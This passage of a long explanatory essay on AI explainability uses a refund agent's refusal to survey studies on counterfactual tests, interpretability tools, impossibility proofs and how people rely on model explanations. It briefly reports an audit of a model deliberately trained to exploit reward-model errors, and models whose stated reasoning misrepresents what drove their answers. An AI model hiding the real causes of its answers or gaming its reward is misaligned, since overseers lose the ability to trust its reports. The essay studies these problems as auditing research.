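| Gemma told to look for bugs | 43% |
| Parameters renamed range and offset | 20% |
| Only max renamed, to a | 17% |
| Only min renamed, to offset | 7% |
| Parameters renamed a and b | 3% |

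The agent concluded that names suggesting a range cause the error, and the evidence is very strong. But it went too far in rejecting its other ideas. It ruled out the idea that Gemma was avoiding any mention of a bug, because the error still occurred 43% of the time when the prompt told Gemma to look for bugs. That instruction halved the error rate, so it clearly mattered too. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the explanations are probably partly wrong or incomplete, and they treat only the measured outcomes of the edits as ground truth.

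CHIVE also found misleading chains of thought without planting any cues. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 answers, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the agent moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers, so the show's position mattered far more than the model's reasoning suggested.

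### Do the tools improve on reading the transcript?

Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims such as "renaming the parameters would change how often this error occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and as false if the change was at most 15. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It then did the same with up to five calls to one of three tools: an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

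The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each figure is the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more probable than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5:

| What the predictor had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Activation oracle as well | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
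| Natural-language autoencoder as well | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Sparse autoencoder as well | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The researchers tried more tool calls, other settings and a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts for each tool, but none of this helped. The result is more credible because the researchers had reason to hope for a better one. Karvonen had led the work on activation oracles, and his three co-authors had helped develop natural-language autoencoders.

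The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. Among 479 claims about edits that did change the behaviour, a model judge found an explicit causal statement in the natural-language autoencoder's output for only 3 (0.6%). Of the individual descriptions, 0.02% contained such a statement. Vaguer hints were common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could infer from the transcript.

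Hints could also mislead. A user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch set, without naming a channel. Gemma called a tool to look up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, as the agent showed by changing that default. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions of the activations kept mentioning famous streamers. The predictor wrongly predicted that the default didn't matter, although it had been narrowly right without the descriptions. In other cases the descriptions corrected a wrong guess, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out overall.

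The study covered only two fairly small open models and excluded behaviours without a clear cause. Nobody knows how well a perfect tool could do, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test attribution graphs or the Jacobian lens. They let predictors read activations but not change them, because a predictor that can intervene could come close to running the experiment itself. That rule is fair for this test, but it excludes the kind of intervention that made the Dallas example convincing.

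### Why audits of specially trained models went better

Similar tools have helped audit models in which researchers had planted a hidden flaw. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the same kind of training as the model that recommended chocolate in soup. With a natural-language autoencoder, the agent could discover that the model was exploiting errors in reward models, even without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in this audit. In an earlier audit by other researchers, they had helped only if they had been trained on the documents that described the errors.

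Karvonen and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the difference. A hidden flaw of this kind shows up as a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation, such as reward-model errors in a question about soup, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. When an ordinary model makes an ordinary mistake, the cause is usually something in the prompt. In the headphones case, the deadline, the delivery date and the earlier returns were all in the context, so a tool's output could include all three whether or not they influenced the refusal.

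Defenders of natural-language autoencoders say their main use is to suggest hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with four published examples in which an autoencoder had pointed to a cause. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour and asked each for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The test may be a little unfair, because whoever wrote the descriptions already knew the answers. Still, the shop could start by asking a capable model for a list of possible causes and then test each one.

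### Training models to predict their own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments as training data. They showed a model one of its own answers, described an edit to the prompt and trained it to say whether the edit would change its behaviour. Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B each learned from about 40,000 such questions. Both became much better at predicting the effects of edits in new conversations, and about as good as Claude Opus 4.8 was when working from the transcript alone.

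The skill also carried over to planted cues, which weren't in the training data, whereas the training used by Cheah and colleagues hardly transferred from one kind of influence to another. But the yes-or-no answers could still be poor. When asked whether a user's opinion had changed its answer, the trained Qwen3-8B answered yes in 82% of the cases where it had and 9% of the cases where it hadn't. The larger model answered yes in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer.

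The improvement doesn't seem to come from access to internal states. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data about Qwen3-8B, and the other way round. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other model predicted its own.

Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The trained explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because they were confident, specific and often wrong. Without this training, the models' explanations didn't help any of the five predictors. Mayne and colleagues had found a gain for every model they tested, but they used yes-or-no decisions about short records, whereas Karvonen and colleagues studied unusual answers to open-ended prompts. Self-explanations may therefore help least when an answer is strange enough that someone would ask about it.

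### What the shop can claim

If the shop rents a closed model, it normally gets text and perhaps token probabilities, but no activations, so it can't use any of these tools to examine the refusal. It knows only what the provider publishes about the model's internals. The graph for the Dallas prompt is good evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku and that prompt, but it doesn't show why another model refused a refund. The shop therefore can't cite such research as evidence that its own agent's answers are explainable.

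A shop that runs an open model has more options. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained autoencoders for several open models, and Anthropic released code for the Jacobian lens. Suppose the engineer finds a "returned goods" feature, suppresses it, and sees refusals of the headphones request fall from 27 in 30 to 12 in 30 (invented numbers). If suppressing unrelated features has no such effect, she can say that this feature contributed to refusals of this request in this model. She can't say that the label captures everything the feature represents or that no other cause mattered. A different explanation of what happens inside the model might also fit her results equally well.

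Any shop that can edit prompts and rerun its agent can use CHIVE's method without access to the model's files. The shop could learn how often the agent refuses the headphones without the note, with a later delivery date, or with the policy reworded. These results would support a stronger causal claim than any description of the agent's activations, and a customer could understand them. An investigation cost Karvonen and colleagues about $1.90 in Claude Opus fees, not counting the cost of running the target model.

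Sometimes no edit to the input can isolate the feature in question. The shop may want to know whether the agent treats a customer as dishonest because of the overall tone of her messages, but rewriting them would change much more than the tone. Tools that read activations would be most useful in such cases, but their output is also hard to check there. If a description of the activations mentions dishonesty, the shop has a reason to investigate further, but it shouldn't give the customer that description as the reason the agent refused her.

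## Could any generated answer be explained in full?

An engineer who runs an open model could save everything that produced the headphones refusal: the model's files, the generation context, the software and every random number used in sampling. Running it all again would produce the same refusal, unless rounding differences changed the result. This record would contain every cause inside the system, but it would not be a full explanation, which also has to identify the causes that mattered and show how they combined.

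In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) estimate how far such a record is from being readable. A small model with 7 billion parameters takes up 56 billion bits at 8 bits per parameter. Someone reading English day and night at a normal speed reads about 4 billion bits a year, so she would need about 14 years to read the parameters alone, without understanding any of them.

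### Four conditions that can't all hold

Perhaps someone could compress the record into a short text that loses nothing. Suzuki and Wang published a proof in May 2026 that the following four conditions can't all hold:

1. The environment is complex, meaning that no short program can work out the right outputs from the inputs.
2. The AI performs well, meaning that it gives the right outputs a high probability.
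3. People can interpret the explanation.
4. The explanation is completely faithful, meaning that a fixed program can compute from it the probability of every possible output, to any precision.

Interpretability is hard to define, so the paper uses shortness instead. A short explanation may still be unintelligible, but people can't read or remember an extremely long one, so if no short explanation exists, no interpretable one does. A long text can be easy to understand if it is regular, such as "01" repeated a million times, but the paper argues that a regular text always has a short equivalent, in this case a one-line program.

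Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to answer y for request x. Let C(y|x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs y when given x, which is called conditional Kolmogorov complexity. If the explanation e has |e| characters of at most L bits each, then

−log₂ Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the request or the answer. The proof treats the explanation as part of a message from which a computer can rebuild the answer:

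1. A fixed program can compute the model's output probabilities from the explanation, so the two together amount to a program for those probabilities.
2. Anyone who has the probabilities can give each answer a code, with shorter codes for likelier answers. A standard method needs at most −log₂ Q(y|x) + 4 bits for answer y.
3. The explanation and the code together are therefore enough to reconstruct y. The term 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) pays for marking where one part of the message ends and the next begins.
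4. No program that outputs y can be shorter than C(y|x), so the parts must add up to at least that length, give or take the constant.

Suppose the shortest program for an answer has 5,000 bits, and the model gives the answer a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Encoding the answer using the model's probabilities then takes about 1,000 bits, so the explanation has to supply the other 4,000, or about 570 characters at 7 bits each (ignoring the logarithm and the constant). A worse model that gave the answer a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰ could have a much shorter explanation.

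Suzuki and Wang expect companies to give up complete faithfulness in practice, unless they are willing to replace their models with simpler and weaker ones. A company can't make the world simpler, it doesn't want worse answers, and an explanation that nobody can read is useless. Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations are never completely faithful.

The result depends on the environment being complex, and nobody can compute how complex it is. Suzuki and Wang argue that a short program that writes well probably doesn't exist, because programs wrote poor text until large models came along. Their argument is plausible, but it isn't part of the proof.

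*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) reaches a related conclusion from a different argument. Any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong for some requests, and a perfect one is exactly as complex as the model. But the errors could all be on requests nobody makes, so the explanation of the headphones refusal could still be right.

### Does the proof cover a single answer?

The inequality holds for each request separately, but it sets only a low minimum for the length of the explanation when the answer is short. A program can always output an answer by containing it word for word, so C(y|x) is never much greater than the length of the answer. For a refusal of 150 characters, the minimum can't be much more than 150 characters, which anyone can read. The constant c is negative, which lowers the minimum further, and its size grows with the length of the program that interprets the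 explanation. If that program has to include information about what refunds and deadlines are, c could easily outweigh everything else. The minimum is higher for long outputs that no one can compress, such as detailed images.

The definition of complete faithfulness also fits the customer's question poorly. She wants to know about the reply she got, but the explanation has to give the exact probability of every reply she could have got, and it doesn't have to name any causes. If the agent could only reply "refuse" or "approve", the note "refuse 60%, approve 40%" would be a completely faithful explanation of its behaviour on this request. Suzuki and Wang point out that their proof also covers internal states if these count as part of the output, but a list of internal states wouldn't show which of them affected the reply.

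So the proof doesn't rule out fully explaining a single refusal. The gaps in attribution graphs and other tools are better evidence that nobody can do so today.

### One attribution, two opposite behaviours

Many explanations are not meant to be complete. Feature attribution, for example, gives each input a number for its contribution to a result, like the "age +0.12" in the medication example. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are two widely used methods. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such numbers can be no better than guessing for predicting how the result would change if an input changed.

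The proof applies to methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the inputs' numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over some comparison cases, called the baseline. Linearity means that if the inputs have separate effects that add up, each input's number depends only on its own effect. Completeness makes the numbers depend on comparison cases that may be very different from the one in question.

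Suppose two refund agents look only at the number of days since delivery, and the baseline consists of one request after 10 days and one after 60. Their chances of refusing are as follows (invented numbers):

| Days since delivery | Agent A refuses | Agent B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 20% |
| 36 | 50% | 95% |
| 41 | 90% | 90% |
| 60 | 80% | 80% |

The baseline average is 50% for both agents, so any complete method gives the 41 days a score of 90 − 50 = +40 points for both. The customer can't tell from this score which agent she is dealing with, even though asking five days earlier would have made agent A much more likely to give her a refund and agent B slightly less likely.

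Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for any score and any behaviour near the case in question, some model has both. If someone uses the score to answer a yes-or-no question about that behaviour, then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

where sensitivity is the chance of correctly answering yes and specificity the chance of correctly answering no, each for the least favourable model. A coin toss does equally well.

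Networks trained on real data might behave better than the worst-case model, so the researchers also tested the methods on eight standard datasets, with 10 networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing when used to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the input mattered at all. Simpler methods sometimes did better on tables of data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

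The proof assumes inputs that can take many values, such as an age or a number of days. A policy passage has only two, present or absent, so the proof doesn't directly cover methods that score passages by removing them. Those methods have a separate problem with redundant passages. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution can fail even for very simple functions if a single group of features is correlated, and that scoring the features as a group can avoid this failure.

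Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times with changed inputs. Their theorem is therefore an argument for counterfactual tests and does not rule out using them to explain the refusal.

### One network, thousands of explanations

With the attribution scores, one explanation fitted models that behave differently. Interpretability research has the opposite problem, because many explanations can fit one model. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for a computer to check huge numbers of candidate explanations. One network learned XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The researchers looked for the network's method in two ways:

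- They searched for circuits, which are parts of the network that give the right outputs on their own, and then worked out which logical steps the neurons could stand for. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each.
- They started from an algorithm and searched for neurons that matched its steps, checking that changes to those neurons had the effects the algorithm predicts. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

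Most of these explanations, more than 45,000 in all, were incompatible with one another. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may be different. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that the problem persists in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but that the different circuits did the same job. This gives engineers more reason to trust an explanation of what a part of the model does than an explanation of where the model does it.

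The second method also needs a limit on how freely researchers may translate between neurons and algorithms. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves, under weak assumptions, that without such a limit any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) summarises the assumptions of a result of this kind: the network gives the right outputs, is large enough to hold the algorithm, and has roughly reversible layers. In the first paper's experiments, flexible translations scored over 80% on the usual test even with untrained networks. If someone claims to have found a date comparison inside the refund agent, the shop should therefore ask how complicated the translation was.

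Competing explanations of how the agent works can all imply that it would approve the request on day 12. A claim about the delivery date can therefore be well established even if nobody knows whether the agent subtracts dates as a clerk would.

### When chance decides

Even a perfect account of the network would not fully explain an answer that the software sampled. Suppose the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.6 and "approve" 0.4 at the deciding token. The policy, the delivery date and the rest of the context explain why refusal had a probability of 0.6 and not 0.1. They can't explain why the agent refused this time, because they would have been the same if it had approved. Only the software's draw explains that. It drew a number between 0 and 1, say 0.37, and chose "refuse" because the number was below 0.6.

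Suzuki and Wang define an AI system as a function of an input and a sequence of random numbers, so fixing both fixes the output. In practice, the software computes its "random" numbers from a starting value, so even the 0.37 has a cause, though it has nothing to do with headphones. But if the shop tells the customer about the draw, she learns that an identical request had a 40% chance of success, which may matter more to her than anything in the policy.

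A recorded draw could also show whether the note about earlier returns made the difference in her case, which refusal rates can't show. Suppose the probability of refusal would have been 0.2 without the note. If the draw was 0.37, the agent would have approved the refund without the note, so the note made the difference. If the draw was 0.15, the agent would have refused either way. This works neatly only because there are two options. With more, the result can depend on the order in which the software lists the tokens, which is irrelevant to whether a customer should get a refund. In any case, the shop's trace doesn't contain the draws.

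How much of the refusal was due to chance also depends on where the explanation starts. Suppose that in 60% of runs the agent searches for time limits, after which it refuses 95% of the time, and in the other 40% it searches for exceptions, after which it refuses 10% of the time. The probability of refusal is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 61% when the customer sends the message, but 95% once the agent has retrieved the passages on time limits. An engineer who looks only at the last step would call the refusal almost inevitable, although there was a 40% chance that the agent would search for exceptions instead.

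### With sampling switched off

If the shop sets the software to always choose the most probable token, it chooses "refuse", which has a probability of 0.6, every time. Identical requests then get identical answers, barring rounding differences, and the explanation no longer needs to include a random draw. The engineer can also compare two versions of a request by running each once, though her results may not apply to a live agent that samples its tokens.

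The agent is no easier to understand without sampling, because the network still computes the 0.6 from the context, and that computation is the same whether or not the software samples afterwards. Removing sampling can also give trivial causes larger effects. If a stray comma raises the probability of refusal from 0.49 to 0.51, an agent that always picks the more probable option switches from certain approval to certain refusal. With sampling, the refusal rate would rise by two percentage points.

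The proof by Suzuki and Wang also covers systems without randomness. For such a system, a completely faithful explanation of one request only has to state the answer, because that answer has a probability of 1. The explanation can therefore be completely faithful without explaining anything, as in "For this request, the agent writes that the 30-day window has passed."

### Explanations answer particular questions

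One reply to these results is that no explanation is complete. An investigator can explain a fire by blaming a faulty heater, without mentioning the oxygen in the room. On this view, an explanation is adequate if it answers the question someone asked. Méloux and colleagues connect this view with the philosophers van Fraassen and Achinstein, and note that someone who holds it could accept several explanations of a network as long as they help to predict or control it.

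A "why" question usually implies a contrast. The customer who asks why the agent refused might have any of these in mind:

| Contrast | What would answer the question |
|---|---|
| A refusal on day 41, but a refund on day 12 | Runs with only the delivery date changed |
| Her refusal, but a refund for someone else on day 41 | Tests of each difference between the two requests or, if there are none, the random draw |
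| A refusal, but no offer of store credit | Runs with different standing instructions |

None of these requires an account of every parameter. The reply therefore supports limited claims, such as "for this request, with this model and these settings, moving the delivery date to 12 days ago cuts refusals from 90% to 3%". This claim leaves out almost everything about the agent, but it answers a specific question and could have turned out to be false.

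The reply doesn't justify a wrong explanation. Someone explaining a fire can leave out the oxygen, but would be wrong to blame the heater if a candle started it. The reply also doesn't resolve the conflict among the XOR explanations, because Méloux and colleagues found incompatible explanations even when they kept the question and the type of explanation the same.

If the adequacy of an explanation depends on the question, nobody can check a seller's claim that an agent is "explainable" until the seller names the question. A buyer may assume the claim covers anything a customer might ask, including why the agent refused that customer and not another, even though the seller hasn't tested for such questions.

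### Using a model that people can read

For some decisions, an organisation can avoid the problem by using a model that people can understand directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should be made with such models rather than with black boxes that have explanations added. She points out that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the black box. If it matches 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong.

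Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. If people mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. A machine-learning method called CORELS produced a model that was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. This model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest.

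Rudin says that interpretable models are often as accurate as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of offences. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally good interpretable model exists, or at least making companies report how well interpretable models do. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes her proposed ban as requiring the deployer to prove that no equally good interpretable model exists, a requirement that would be very hard to satisfy.

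The refund decision suits Rudin's argument. The delivery date, the time limit and the customer's loyalty status are meaningful features, so ordinary code can apply a rule to make the decision and the language model can write the message. The rule then explains the decision completely. The shop might have hundreds of rules, but only a few would apply to any one request, and Rudin notes that a large set of rules can still give a short explanation of each decision.

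A readable rule is also easier to adjust for facts the model never received than the results of counterfactual tests are. Rudin doubts that statements such as "with $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified" are enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because people often have to consider such facts. If the customer spent two weeks of the refund period in hospital, a staff member can add 14 days to a written limit. Knowing how often the agent refuses on other dates wouldn't tell the staff member how much allowance to make.

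Her argument doesn't extend to the wording of the message, or to tasks such as summarising a contract, because no known set of readable rules does these well. Her evidence is mainly about predictions from structured data, although she thinks some forms of interpretability are possible for images too.

The language model can also affect the decision if it supplies the facts to which the code applies the rule. Suppose the policy allows late refunds for faulty goods, and the customer writes that the left side "crackles sometimes". If the model decides whether that counts as a fault, the shop can show her the rule, but nobody can fully explain the model's finding, which settles the case. The shop can at least show her the entry "faulty: no" and let her correct it.

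## Does partial information help people judge an answer?

Showing a customer the entry "faulty: no" helps her only if she reads it and notices that it's wrong. The same is true of a policy passage, a citation or a page of reasoning. In experiments, such information has often made people more confident without helping them catch a model's mistakes, although a few forms have helped.

### Trust, reliance and accuracy

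Suppose an employee checks the agent's refusals before the shop sends them. Her trust in the agent is an attitude. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) uses "reliance" for behaviour, which here means how often she lets a refusal stand. The shop also cares about accuracy, meaning how many of her final decisions are right.

Explanations can make a reviewer more accurate overall even though she catches fewer errors. Suppose an AI system refuses 100 refund requests, and 90 of the refusals are correct. Without explanations, the reviewer approves 80 of the correct refusals and overturns 4 of the 10 wrong ones, so 84 of her decisions are right. With persuasive explanations, she approves all 100 refusals, so 90 of her decisions are right, but ten customers wrongly lose their refunds instead of six. Researchers call reliance appropriate when people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, so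 a study has to report how often people do each.

### Explanations and sources on hard questions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured both. They recruited 308 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with help from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. An answer came alone, with a paragraph of supporting details (the explanation), with three links to sources, or with both:

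| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

When Theta was wrong, an explanation made people more confident in their final answers and raised their rating of Theta's justification from 2.81 to 5.51 out of 7. Yet the share who answered correctly fell from 21.8% to 17.2%. People can therefore feel better about an answer while their decisions get slightly worse, although these ratings aren't quite the same as trust.

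Explanations also led people to accept more of the right answers, so overall accuracy rose from 44.5% to 47.7%. Sources alone did better, at 52.6%, because people rejected more of the wrong answers. Which is best depends on how often the model is right. If the rates in the table held for a better model, explanations with sources would produce more correct decisions than sources alone once the model was right more than about 57% of the time. The employee would still catch fewer errors with the explanations. (People accepted wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.)

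Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong and sources were available, people who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Some of that gap may exist because people chose whether to click, and more careful people may have been more likely to do so. The sources in this study were real, relevant and mostly accurate. But in the audits of AI-written reports, many cited pages didn't support the claim, and opening those pages would help only a reader who noticed the mismatch.

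Contradictions in the explanations also seem to have helped people judge wrong answers. When the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, people were right 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. According to one explanation, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it listed were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, though, and the researchers hadn't planned this, so those three questions may have differed in other ways.

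In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues had 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses explained, somewhat faithfully, how it had reached its answers. One of them considered a citation an explanation because it implied that the information came from that source. If a shop puts links under its agent's answers, some customers will probably make the same inference.

### Citations that few people check

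Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 participants recruited through Prolific ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to pages that a web search had found for the answer, while others saw random links taken from earlier participants' questions.

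Average trust was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for those with one and 8.17 for those with five. Participants checked citations on fewer than 10% of the answers that had them, even though hovering over a citation number to see the web address counted as a check.

Ding and colleagues say in their abstract that citations increased trust even when they were random, but the evidence for that is thin. In their regression, citations raised trust by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, and random ones lowered it by 0.27. They don't test whether the remaining gain of about 0.13 differs from zero. When people did check random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations. The analysis also seems to treat each person's ten ratings as independent, which would make all of the results look more certain than they are. The study supports the conclusion that citations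 raised trust a little and that people rarely checked them, but it didn't measure whether anyone judged the answers more accurately.

### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

Reading a model's reasoning takes more effort than glancing at a link, but the reader may still misunderstand how the model used it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with 80 graduates on Prolific and two open models' reasoning on school maths problems:

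1. The researchers deleted one earlier sentence from the reasoning and had the model write a later sentence again.
2. If the new sentence had a different meaning, the deleted one had mattered.
3. Participants saw the later sentence and four earlier ones, of which only one had mattered, and picked the one they thought it was. As a hint, they saw how the later sentence would have begun without it.

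Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Nobody scored above 48%. Taking longer didn't help, and neither did a technical background or experience with AI. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

In one problem, about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although the one that gives the distance is an obvious choice. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model started to plan its next step instead.

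This example also shows a weakness of the test. The distance was also in the original question, so the model could still use it after it was deleted from the reasoning. Someone who picked the sentence with the distance may have been right that the model needed that fact. The test also measures effects on the next sentence, not on the answer. Still, a reader can't rely on the text's apparent logic to learn why the model wrote a particular step.

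Readers can also miss plain errors in the reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who noticed a planted error trusted the model much less, but those who missed it trusted the model about as much as when the reasoning had no error. So publishing the reasoning protects only readers who can find the mistake.

### Predicting the model's next answer

A customer might use an explanation to predict how the agent will treat her next request. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave 28 volunteers a similar task. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a related question. They then read GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and predicted again.

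Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions in 700. Hong and Roth write in the abstract that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for people as well as for models. That overstates the human result, since accuracy didn't improve for two of the seven kinds of related question, and they give no significance test for the overall gain. Everyone saw the explanation second, so some of the extra confidence may have come from thinking about the question twice.

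Some explanations misled people. In one, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and so changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

Models that made the same kind of prediction gained 15 to 32 percentage points on average from the explanations. On the questions that people also answered, a model's predictions matched the people's only about 60% of the time. The gains Mayne and colleagues measured with models may therefore be much larger than a customer's.

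### When explanations helped

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Those who saw a model's prediction with an explanation got 72.5% right, and those who saw only the prediction got 48.5%. The model alone scored 60%, so people with explanations did better than if they had copied it, though they still corrected fewer than half of its mistakes. The explanations probably helped because a reasoning question contains most of what a reader needs to check an argument. By contrast, explanations in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) seemed to make people rely more on a model's predictions without making their decisions more accurate on average.

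If people can't check an argument themselves, it may help to show them the other side. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates a model's answers to problems from an engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of them. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. There were 25 people in each group:

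| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and the 95% interval extends roughly 14 points either side of the 7-point drop, so the drop could be chance. According to the abstract, reasoning traces also made people accept answers whether or not they were right. But in the table, people who saw the full reasoning accepted right answers more often and wrong ones just as often.

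Palod and colleagues also asked people whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the full reasoning texts. But a different model wrote the one-sided arguments after the first model had answered, so they couldn't be a record of how the first model reached its answer. If a seller surveys users about whether they understand an agent's decisions, an invented justification could therefore score higher than the actual reasoning text.

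### From crowd workers to trained staff

Most of these participants were paid to judge questions from outside their own work. The shop's employee knows the refund policy, sees the same kinds of case every day and has limited time for each. Her knowledge should help her check an answer. In the exam study, the few people who said they already knew the solution judged 80% of the answers correctly without an explanation. Her knowledge may not help her interpret a model's reasoning, since background made no difference in the test by Levy and colleagues.

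Her agent is also right far more often than the models in these experiments, many of which were wrong half the time. If she rarely sees errors, she may stop looking for them.

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) studied 26 researchers and engineers who revised model-written text about scientific papers. They did one task with ordinary source citations and another with an interface that split the model's answers into claims, matched each claim to evidence in the papers, and marked unsupported claims and omissions.

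With the detailed evidence, participants' trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but they edited its text no more than before. Reliance, measured as one minus the share of words changed, was 0.73 with citations and 0.75 with the detailed evidence, where 1 would mean an untouched draft. That difference could easily be chance. Over half of the participants complained about the time limit of around twenty minutes per task, and one said it made them depend on the AI more. The system was also slow, and participants found the new interface harder to use.

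Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured how much people edited the text but didn't count the errors they caught. A careful reader who checked every claim and found it correct would also have left the text alone. So the study shows that more sceptical staff don't necessarily change what they do, but it doesn't show whether they missed mistakes. It included only 26 people from one organisation, so it can't settle how far the findings on crowd workers apply to staff.

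Agent traces are harder to check than a paragraph with citations. The experts who labelled failed runs for Zhang and colleagues spent far longer on each one than an employee could spend on a refund. *AgentTrails* (2026) presents a prototype that turns an agent's log into a diagram of the dependencies between steps, which are hard to see in the raw log. It also uses a language model to summarise patterns and explain selected steps, and staff would have to check those explanations too. The diagram should save time, but people may not catch more errors with it.

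The shop can test whether its employees judge refusals better with the policy passage and order record or with the agent's explanation. It could mix 40 refusals it knows to be wrong into their ordinary work, before any decision reaches a customer, and show the passage and record with half of the cases and the explanation with the rest. It should then count how many wrong refusals and how many correct ones the employees overturn in each half. Asking them which version they trust more wouldn't measure how well they judge the refusals.

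## What must an organisation be able to explain by law, and what may it advertise?

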